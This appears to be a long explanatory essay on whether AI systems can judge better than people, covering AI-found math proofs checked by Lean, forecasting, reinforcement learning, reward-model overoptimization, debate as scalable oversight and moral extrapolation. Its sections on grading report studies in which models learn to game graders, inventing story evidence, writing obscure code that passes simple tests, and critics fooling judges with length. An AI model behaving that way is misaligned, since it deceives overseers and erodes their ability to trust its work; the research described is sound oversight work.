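A language model first solved a fairly famous math problem in May 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if we place *n* points on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number grows hardly any faster than *n*, but an OpenAI model found arrangements where it grows faster than that. The mathematician Noga Alon called this answer surprising in a comment that OpenAI published, and he thought every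 mathematician in the field had probably worked on the problem.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of further results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription.

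### What the machines proved

On 18 October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof eight days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn round. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. They had also posed the 1991 problem and shown that the Kakeya conjecture would follow from it. After the proof, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand the new results.

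The next result concerns multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The lowest possible exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4. For very large tables, doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.76, instead of the 4 that an exponent of 2 would give.

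Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof came in two halves. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof, based on a theory of Strassen's, that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. Several researchers soon found their own proofs, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three others showed that this kind of argument could never get below 9/4, but a different kind might have.

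On 24 November the model proved that no faster method exists. The proof assumes that there is one and uses it to keep compressing networks that test whether a list contains a repeated word. Eventually the networks would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the assumption must be false.

The December result is about what it means for two spaces to be the same. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the problem with the function *y* = *x*³, which matches the points of one line with the points of another, continuously in both directions. The match isn't smooth, because the graph of the inverse function, the cube root, is vertical at zero. But the function *y* = *x* does match the two lines smoothly.

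The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. In papers dated 4 December, OpenAI's model constructed spaces that match the sphere continuously but not smoothly. It ruled out every smooth match at once by showing that these spaces differ from the sphere in a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly. Human mathematicians had posed the question and developed the theory behind that quantity, and Michael Freedman had settled the continuous version in 1982.

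People contributed most to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the prime numbers. A standard formula gives an estimate of 50,849,235 primes below a billion, 1,701 too many. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error in this estimate for numbers up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved it.

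*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began the search in an easier mathematical setting, then steered it towards another where he saw a chance to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge is, in a broad sense, one of Claude's makers, so the case shows what a machine and one of its makers could do together that neither had done alone.

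A person may still prove the Riemann Hypothesis without a machine. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a draft proof of about 900 pages for months, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the proof didn't change their opinion. The Erdős problem and the 9/4 result are better evidence for Ashby. A machine that took a vote among specialists would have answered 2 instead of 9/4, and a model that had learned only to predict what specialists write probably would have too.

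### A proof checker as selector

Ashby's selector keeps changing the system until a test *g(x)* gives 1. In these cases *x* is a proposed proof and the test is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Thomas Hales, who proved a famous conjecture about stacking cannonballs, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he explains that people leave this checking to software because it takes so many steps.

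An old trick shows what such a checker catches. Let *a* = *b*. Then *a*² = *ab*, and subtracting *b*² from both sides gives

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

Cancelling (*a* − *b*) gives *a* + *b* = *b*, or 2 = 1 if both numbers are 1. A tired reader may miss the error. Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. No such proof exists here, so Lean rejects the step, however convincing the surrounding text.

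A model can submit a proof to Lean, a proof checker, see which step failed, and try again. This feedback is much more informative than the loss of a chess game. The model can also divide a long proof into small theorems and have Lean check each one separately, so in Ashby's terms the problem allows partial successes, which the model can keep while it works on the rest.

The people who set the problem need to write only the statement of the theorem. According to Maier, the file that states the 9/4 result is short and readable. It defines a calculation as a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one unit, and defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate that any such calculation can achieve. Anyone who can follow those definitions knows what the model proved, even if they can't follow the 111 pages of argument.

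The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that software can check a proof much faster than a person could read it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician, Alpöge, released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish. Yet the organizations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, after several separate checking programs had accepted it. The proof could be wrong only if all those programs had bugs that let the same mistake through.

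Outsiders have also checked part of the 9/4 proof. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the Lean code for the theorem about networks and repeated words, then running it through two checkers written in different programming languages, both of which accepted it.

Lean can't check, however, whether the stated theorem is the right one. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts still have to compare the formal statement with the original, and the differences can be small. For example, if we declare 2 and 3 as natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0, so a careless translation could make a conjecture easier to prove or even trivial. Ashby's list of social aims has the same weakness, but a mathematical statement may be only a page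 long, and many experts can read it.

OpenAI's withdrawals suggest that the selector matters a lot. Only 42 per cent of the results in the October release came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues say repairs are normal in work this difficult. The three papers it withdrew that month, all in algebraic geometry, contained a sign error, and none had a Lean proof.

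### Did the machines only search harder?

In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on a rival proof, called this "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". If the comparison were exact, it would weaken Ashby's argument, because Deep Blue won mostly by examining more positions than Kasparov did.

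The amount of text needed for the October results suggests otherwise. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. That is roughly 750,000 to 15 million English words. A person talking at an ordinary speed for eight hours a day would need ten working days to say the lower number of words, or about ten months to say the higher.

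Mathematicians had spent far longer than that on the famous problems, so the model didn't succeed by considering more possibilities than the whole profession had. It seems to have been better at choosing which ones to consider, which is what Ashby meant by judgment.

The average in this comparison may hide a few very expensive proofs, and it excludes the failures on the other 3,600 problems. The model had also absorbed much more mathematics than any one person can read. According to Alon, its solution to Erdős's problem about points on a plane used fairly sophisticated tools from another field, algebraic number theory. Some of its advantage over individuals may therefore come from combining what different people know. But people who knew those tools could have talked to people who knew the problem, and in all those years they hadn't found this solution.

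### Variation by a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025 (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to Ashby's original machine, with variation and selection in separate parts. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version of the program and returns a score. The system shows a language model some earlier versions with their scores and asks for an improvement. The evaluator then scores the new version, and if it does well, the system adds it to the collection from which later prompts draw.

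AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. The new method also helps with larger matrices, because each entry can itself be a matrix, multiplied by the same method. Applied repeatedly, it reduces the number of multiplications for n-by-n matrices from roughly n^2.807 to n^2.792 (the exponents are log₄ 49 and log₄ 48). Mathematicians already had methods with lower exponents, so the advance was in the four-by-four case, where no one had improved on Strassen's count for 56 years.

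AlphaEvolve varied a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than the methods themselves, and the evaluator scored each version of the program by the methods it found. The DeepMind researchers chose a machine that chose a search program, much as Ashby's company directors appoint a manager who selects the staff.

Friedberg's program also varied and selected computer code, but it made its changes blindly. A language model has been trained on a great deal of code and usually proposes changes that at least make sense. The results got worse when the researchers replaced their mixture of models with only a small one, and also when the system stopped building on its earlier successes, so neither the model's judgment nor the selection would have been enough alone.

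Using a language model instead of noise to propose programs brings back the danger Ashby noted in 1951 of eliminating too many possibilities. If every programmer has dismissed an approach, a model that learned from their code will seldom propose it, and the evaluator can only score programs that have been proposed.

### Predicting what will happen

Lean can check a proof in hours or days, but nobody can check a forecast until the event happens or fails to happen. Even then, a good forecaster may have been unlucky. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

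(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Answering 50 per cent to everything earns 0.25.

The Riemann proof provides an example. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, whether anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2026. According to Williams, they gave it a 10 per cent chance. That forecast scored (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, which is terrible. The mathematician Terence Tao did no better, having recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten, so we need many questions to judge a forecaster.

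The same institute runs ForecastBench, which tests people and language models on hundreds of questions about the future. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Based on the models' steady improvement, the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. The models were improving fast enough that a year-old gap is a poor guide to how the two compare now. The gap does show that forecasting lagged behind chess, where machines had passed the best people decades earlier.

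Language models have outperformed experts at predicting the results of neuroscience research. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models and 171 neuroscientists pairs of summaries of recent studies. One summary in each pair was genuine, and the other had an altered result. The models picked the genuine one 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for the neuroscientists.

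Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the genuine summaries. The models must also have been using more than any odd wording in the altered sentences, because their accuracy fell a great deal when they saw only the sentences containing the result, without the background and methods. Still, recognizing a true result next to a false one is easier than predicting it without being shown any options.

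Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to what a research director does. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, they asked human experts and a language model which of two competing ideas for AI research had worked better when both were tried. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. The model, which had been trained on the outcomes of past comparisons and could look up related papers, was right 64.4 per cent of the time.

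The trained model reached 77 per cent accuracy on the full set of questions, while o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, did no better than chance even when it could look up the same papers. Reading the papers evidently wasn't enough. The trained model had also learned from thousands of cases where an experiment had determined the answer.

### Does training create the ability?

Before a language model is trained on checkable answers, it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The further training might teach it something new, or only make it more likely to use what it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Reinforcement learning here means rewarding the model for correct answers, and the base model is the model before that training.

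They let both versions try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the base model solves problem A on 20 per cent of its attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. Training raises the success rate on A to 90 per cent but lowers it on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent of problems on average and the base model 11 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves only A, while the base model almost always solves both.

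Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models were well ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made the models more reliable without giving them new ways of reasoning, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this. In one of the competitions the researchers used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer 63 per cent of the time. The researchers read some of the base models' answers to the hardest problems and found correct reasoning behind most of them. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

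Liu, Diao and colleagues, at the chip company Nvidia, replied that such training had usually been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming. On some puzzles, the base model failed on every attempt, while the trained model succeeded nearly every time. The training helped most where the base model had been weakest. In some areas of mathematics where the base model was already good, they saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found.

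Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a puzzle once in 1,000 attempts has about a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. And if its chance of solving the puzzle were zero, reward could never have started to help, because the model would never have earned any.

But practice can make a very rare success common. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will complete all ten about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete all ten 35 per cent of the time. The base model could sometimes get each step right, but that doesn't mean it already had the ability to solve the whole problem, any more than knowing the rules of chess means a child can play like Capablanca.

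The 2026 experiment by Morris and colleagues supports Yue's side for ordinary school and competition mathematics, because a correction of only 13 numbers can't have held much new mathematics. Most of the gain must have come from skills the model already had.

Which side is right may not matter much for Ashby's question. Nobody had written down a proof that the matrix exponent is 9/4, so the model can't have copied one. If the model could already find the proof after training on human mathematics, then a model can learn more from people's writing than those people knew. It might have found the proof only once in a million attempts, and nobody would have noticed without a way to check them.

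## What happens when people, not outcomes, decide what is better?

Lean can reject a bad proof, but it can't help choose between two essays or two pieces of medical advice. For these choices, developers rely heavily on human grading. They use the grades to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can grade millions of answers.

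David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this limits what the machine can become. They point out that an expert who grades a health assistant's advice without seeing what happens to the patients who follow it is prejudging it. Relying on such grades, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the machine can't discover strategies that its graders undervalue. The expert of the 1890s who rewarded his machine for trading bishops for knights would have limited it in this way.

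Silver and Sutton accept human feedback from someone who has eaten a cake and says it was tasty, but not from a chef who judges it by the recipe alone. They would reward machines for reports of outcomes like this, or for a user's exam marks or resting heart rate, and let the user's satisfaction adjust which results count. A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, strongly denies that they know how to make such machines care about human welfare. Someone also has to choose the measurements, just as someone had to write Ashby's list of social aims.

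### Choosing and producing

Which of the numbers 17, 29, 38, 46, 53, 61, 74 and 88 add up to exactly 200? There are 256 possible selections, and most people would need a few minutes to find one that works. But anyone can check in seconds that 38 + 74 + 88 = 200. Each number we add to the list doubles the number of possible selections but adds at most one number to the sum we have to check. With forty numbers there are more than a trillion selections, and checking one is still easy.

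Computer scientists call the problems that a program can solve quickly P, and those whose answers it can check quickly NP. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the two classes as an analogy for training. A machine that imitates people can do no more than people can, except avoid their unsystematic errors, as Goldberg's formulas did. A machine that people grade can learn to do anything they can check. For example, anyone can see whether a robot landed on its feet after a backflip, even though hardly anyone could control its joints to perform one.

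An early success with language models was summarizing Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected people's choices between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and used it to train a language model. Judges preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). A perfect imitator of the human writers would have been preferred 50 per cent of the time. The model also outperformed much larger models that had only learned by imitation.

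Human grading therefore produced a model that outperformed the people who wrote its examples. But human preferences were also the measure of success, so the experiment couldn't reveal flaws in those preferences. If readers overvalue confidence, the model will have learned to sound confident, and the same readers will have rated its summaries higher for it.

So Silver and Sutton are wrong if they mean that human grading can never make a machine perform better than the graders. Their claim is more plausible for ideas the graders can't recognize. For instance, a grader in 1517 would have rejected the design for an air conditioner.

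### When the machine outruns its grader

Graders also make mistakes that a machine can learn to exploit. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but contains a trick that earns it full marks. If we take the highest-scoring of ten answers, the chance that at least one of them contains the trick is about 1 per cent, but if we take the highest-scoring of 5,000, it is about 99 per cent. The grader is no worse than before, but we find his mistakes more often because we search through more answers for one he likes.

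Gao and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more grades than they could get from people, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human graders. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimized language models against those, and scored the results with the gold standard. The learned score kept rising, but beyond a certain point the gold-standard score fell, which they called overoptimization.

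For models trained by reinforcement learning, the gold-standard score follows the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its original habits, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is a half, the score is 1 when *d* is 1 and reaches its peak of 1.36 when *d* is about 2.7. By the time *d* is 5, the score is back to about 1, and at 7.4 all the improvement has gone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits newer methods, which learn from people's choices without a separate reward model.

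More grades help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple case in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If graders make *M* comparisons, the machine's average gain is at most

σ √(2 log(1 + 2M))

This is because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. The machine has no information about the rest, so it can't do better than choose the best answer among those people compared. The limit is 3.9 standard deviations above the average with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million.

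This limit applies even to graders who never make a mistake. It assumes that a grade for one answer gives the machine no information about any other. That seems too pessimistic, since a model that has learned that people dislike invented quotations can avoid them everywhere. Still, when Aouad and colleagues ran the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons, the improvement grew roughly as their formula predicts. On this account the ceiling can be passed, but each further rise requires many times more grading than the last.

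The gold standard in these experiments was another model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on human grades. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the results were correct. Each person had three minutes for a question, with access to the story, or ten minutes for a program.

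Training the models raised the graders' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In one version of the story task, graders accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards. The models had learned to invent evidence from the story. On the programming task, graders usually tried a program on two or three simple cases, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read.

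These results became well known, but they are weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off very early during training. In about 87 per cent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to be more persuasive.

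When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole story and switched to a newer language model, training raised the share of correct answers from 49 to 72 per cent. They retested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human graders. They also accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's experiment is good evidence of what happens when the grader can judge only how an argument sounds, but much weaker evidence about ordinary training.

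A later experiment has no such gap, though its judge was a machine. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems and used a weaker model as the judge. RLAIF is the same kind of training with an AI as the judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself. The trained model reached 72.6 per cent without being given any correct answers to learn from. As training continued, the judge approved more and more of the model's solutions while fewer of them were right.

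A student trained with an answer checker reached 77.3 per cent. The judge's limited ability therefore did hold back the student it graded, but that student's limit was still several points above what the judge could do itself. Staying at that level was harder than reaching it. The judge's grades rise throughout training, so someone who has only those grades can't tell when to stop.

### Two arguers and a weak judge

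Irving and colleagues proposed helping the judge by having two strong models argue in front of him. Each is rewarded only for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The paper's central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of Go. If AlphaZero shows a novice its best move, the novice can't tell whether it is good. But another copy of AlphaZero can show the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game is over. The novice can then judge the whole argument by counting the score, even though he understands none of the moves.

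The method also works for questions that aren't games. Suppose Alice says there are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and Bob disagrees. The judge can't count them, so he asks Alice how many there are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They then split that half in the same way. After 30 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime, which takes at most an afternoon with a calculator. If Alice's total was right, she can give correct counts at every split, and Bob can't point to a wrong one.

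The hope rests on a branch of computer science called interactive proofs. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described a checker with little computing power that questions an untrusted prover with unlimited power. A few years later, Adi Shamir completed a proof that such a checker can get reliable answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in any game with a moderate limit on its length. Irving and colleagues showed that a debate between two perfect arguers covers the same problems.

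The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a long calculation in which every step combines two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, the result Alice gave for it and the two results it came from. For a calculation with *s* steps, this takes at most

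log₂ *s* + 3

bits. A calculation with a billion steps therefore needs only 33 yes-or-no facts from the judge's reading.

This assumes that Bob can find the wrong step and that the judge is never wrong about it. Finding the step might take more computing than any real machine has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) partly addresses this with debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect the larger reward even if its computing time is limited. The judge's mistakes are harder to prevent. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it. Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice opens with something false that the judge already believes, nothing Bob says will change the judge's mind.

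The first test used a program as the judge instead of a person. Irving and colleagues trained it to recognize handwritten digits from six of their pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. They then had an honest program and a lying one take turns choosing the pixels, and made the liar commit to a false digit beforehand. The true digit won for 88.9 per cent of the pictures. The judge had an advantage that a judge of ordinary arguments doesn't have, because the arguers could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about their colour.

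Later experiments, which used language, had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that debate tended to help when the arguers could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the text too, the advantage shrank or disappeared. Some of the early success may therefore have come from arguers supplying evidence the judge lacked, which is useful but doesn't help a judge who has all the evidence and can't follow it.

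Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the information the other models had. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also stopped checking the solution itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Five pairings are too few to establish that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at this task, but the explanation is plausible, since we learn little from an adviser who knows no more than we do.

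Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added no measurable benefit, whereas the argument about primes had 30 rounds. The problems may have been too short to need more, or models may not yet argue in a way that narrows down a disagreement.

Kenton and colleagues went further and used debate for training. They had the same model play both the student and a critic, which tried to persuade the weaker judge that the student's answer was wrong. The student reached 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6, closing 45 per cent of the gap to a student trained with an answer checker. More importantly, it stayed near that level for much longer, and the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones. With an even weaker judge, the student learned to fool it sooner, but letting the student reply to the critic made up for this.

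The critic had the same incentive as the student. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time, because their length impressed the judge. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words. They expect that without some such restriction, debate training will usually produce a critic that fools the judge. But the word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining anything complicated.

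Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest large test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as supersonic aircraft policy, and arranged for roughly half of the judges to start with a false belief about them. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Judges who heard from only one adviser, who might be arguing for either side, didn't improve.

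It is encouraging that people did abandon false beliefs. Their accuracy is less encouraging, because tossing a coin between two statements is right half the time. When groups of judges voted, with some votes counting for more than others, their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related topic that the debate hadn't covered, the improvement was small enough to be chance.

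Language models were less reliable judges than people in one respect, because debate sometimes made their judgments worse. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar models, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in more varied panels.

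Debate may not be the best arrangement even for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two strong models work through their disagreement step by step and show the judge how they settled it. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with this than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 per cent worse. The obvious danger is that two models with the same misconception will agree on it, and the judge will see only their agreement.

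### Moral judgment

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could check the judges' decisions. Irving and colleagues remark that a person can easily believe that debate can tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it can settle hard moral questions. The argument about primes ends with a number anyone can test, but a judge may accept or reject the final claim in an argument about slavery because of how his parents brought him up.

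Silver and Sutton imagine training a machine on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago, so that it explains physical events by spirits. They say it could correct such errors by making predictions and running experiments. That is a good answer for physics, but no experiment would show a machine trained on the answers of a slave-owning society that slavery is wrong.

In a 2007 essay, *Archimedes's Chronophone*, Yudkowsky supposes that we could telephone the Greek mathematician Archimedes and give him advice. The telephone transmits the way we arrived at our words instead of the words. If we recommend votes for women because everyone around us approves of them, Archimedes hears advice to install a virtuous tyrant, because everyone around him approves of that. If we start out wanting to defend equality and build a clever argument for it, he hears an equally clever argument for the privileges of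 rich landowners, which is the conclusion a speaker in his time would have wanted to defend.

Yet somebody must once have come to oppose slavery without setting out to. Yudkowsky thinks the telephone to Archimedes could transmit whatever that person did. "To get nonobvious output, you need nonobvious input," he writes. If we have seriously doubted our own culture's methods, and not just pretended to, Archimedes would hear serious doubts about his culture's.

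We can use the story to test a way of building moral judgment into a machine by asking what would have happened if Archimedes's neighbours had used the same method. If they had graded a machine's answers about slavery, they would have trained it to defend slavery. Giving it a list of values they approved of would have had the same result. The test doesn't show which method would pass, and to use it we have to assume that our view of slavery is an improvement on theirs.

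Yudkowsky had proposed a method three years earlier, called coherent extrapolated volition. The builders tell the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and to act where those wishes agree. They don't tell it what is good. In the simplest case, a man points to box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense, he wants box B. We can easily work that out, and Yudkowsky hoped to do the same for humanity's deeper wishes.

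The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a case of "indirect normativity", which means specifying how to find the right values and leaving the machine to find them. This resembles Ashby's division of labour, except that Ashby's designer still wrote the test for success, and here the machine must also work out the test. Bostrom also considered telling the machine to do what is morally right. That instruction would fail if nothing is morally right, and if something is, we might hate what it turns out to be. As a compromise, he suggested that the machine should do what our extrapolated wishes favour, within the limits of what is morally permissible.

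No one knows how to carry out such an extrapolation. Anthropic attempts something related but more practical in its 2026 constitution, which sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company describes its task as creating entities "whose capabilities may come to rival or exceed our own". The constitution treats ethics as an open subject, and a passage quoted in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'* tells Claude that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". Anthropic hopes that where Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them see further too. Meanwhile, it wants Claude to behave conventionally, even if Claude's reflections lead it to unconventional conclusions.

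The commentary that quotes the passage calls for firmer guidance for a system that already has so much influence. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite worry, that much of what people call ethics fits past circumstances too closely and that our intuitions will be less trustworthy in new situations. Both complaints are reasonable, because a machine keeps its makers' mistakes if it can never depart from their ethics, but letting it depart from them requires some way of determining when it should.

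### Whose values, and better by what standard?

Extrapolation has to start from somebody, so before the machine had improved anyone's judgment, its builders would have to decide whether to include infants, people who aren't born yet, or animals. In Archimedes's city, they would probably have included only free men. The method might still have corrected this if free men who knew more would have come to care about everyone else, but we would be relying on the method to find out whether they would.

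Even a fixed group may have no common wish. Suppose one person ranks three policies A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy the machine chooses, a majority would prefer another. Knowing more might bring the three closer together, but nothing guarantees it. Yudkowsky proposes that the machine act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is cautious but could leave it with very little to do.

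A more basic doubt is whether moral questions have right answers. The rules of chess determine which positions are won, so the masters who undervalued bishops were mistaken whether or not anyone ever noticed. If moral questions have answers in the same sense, a machine could in principle judge them better than its makers. If they don't, "better" has to mean better by someone's standards, and those standards may depend on how the person arrived at them. Someone who hears the arguments for animal rights before the arguments for human needs may settle on a different view from someone who hears them in the opposite order. Even if we could predict perfectly what each person would conclude, we might have no reason to prefer one conclusion to the other.

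This also makes it hard to tell improvement from drift, in which values change without getting better. People usually approve of past changes in their values because they judge those changes by the values they have now. A society that had become cruel would see its gentler ancestors as weak. Later approval is therefore poor evidence that values have improved, whether they belong to a person, a society or a machine that other machines have graded.

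We can judge a change of mind partly by how it came about. Someone who changes his mind because he learned a fact could have agreed beforehand that learning it was a good idea, but he wouldn't have agreed to be flattered or worn down. This distinction seems to be why Anthropic uses the word "legitimate" in its hope for Claude. It is difficult to apply to a machine that was rewarded in training for answers people liked, because sound and flattering arguments can both earn that reward, and the person it persuades may not know which he has heard.

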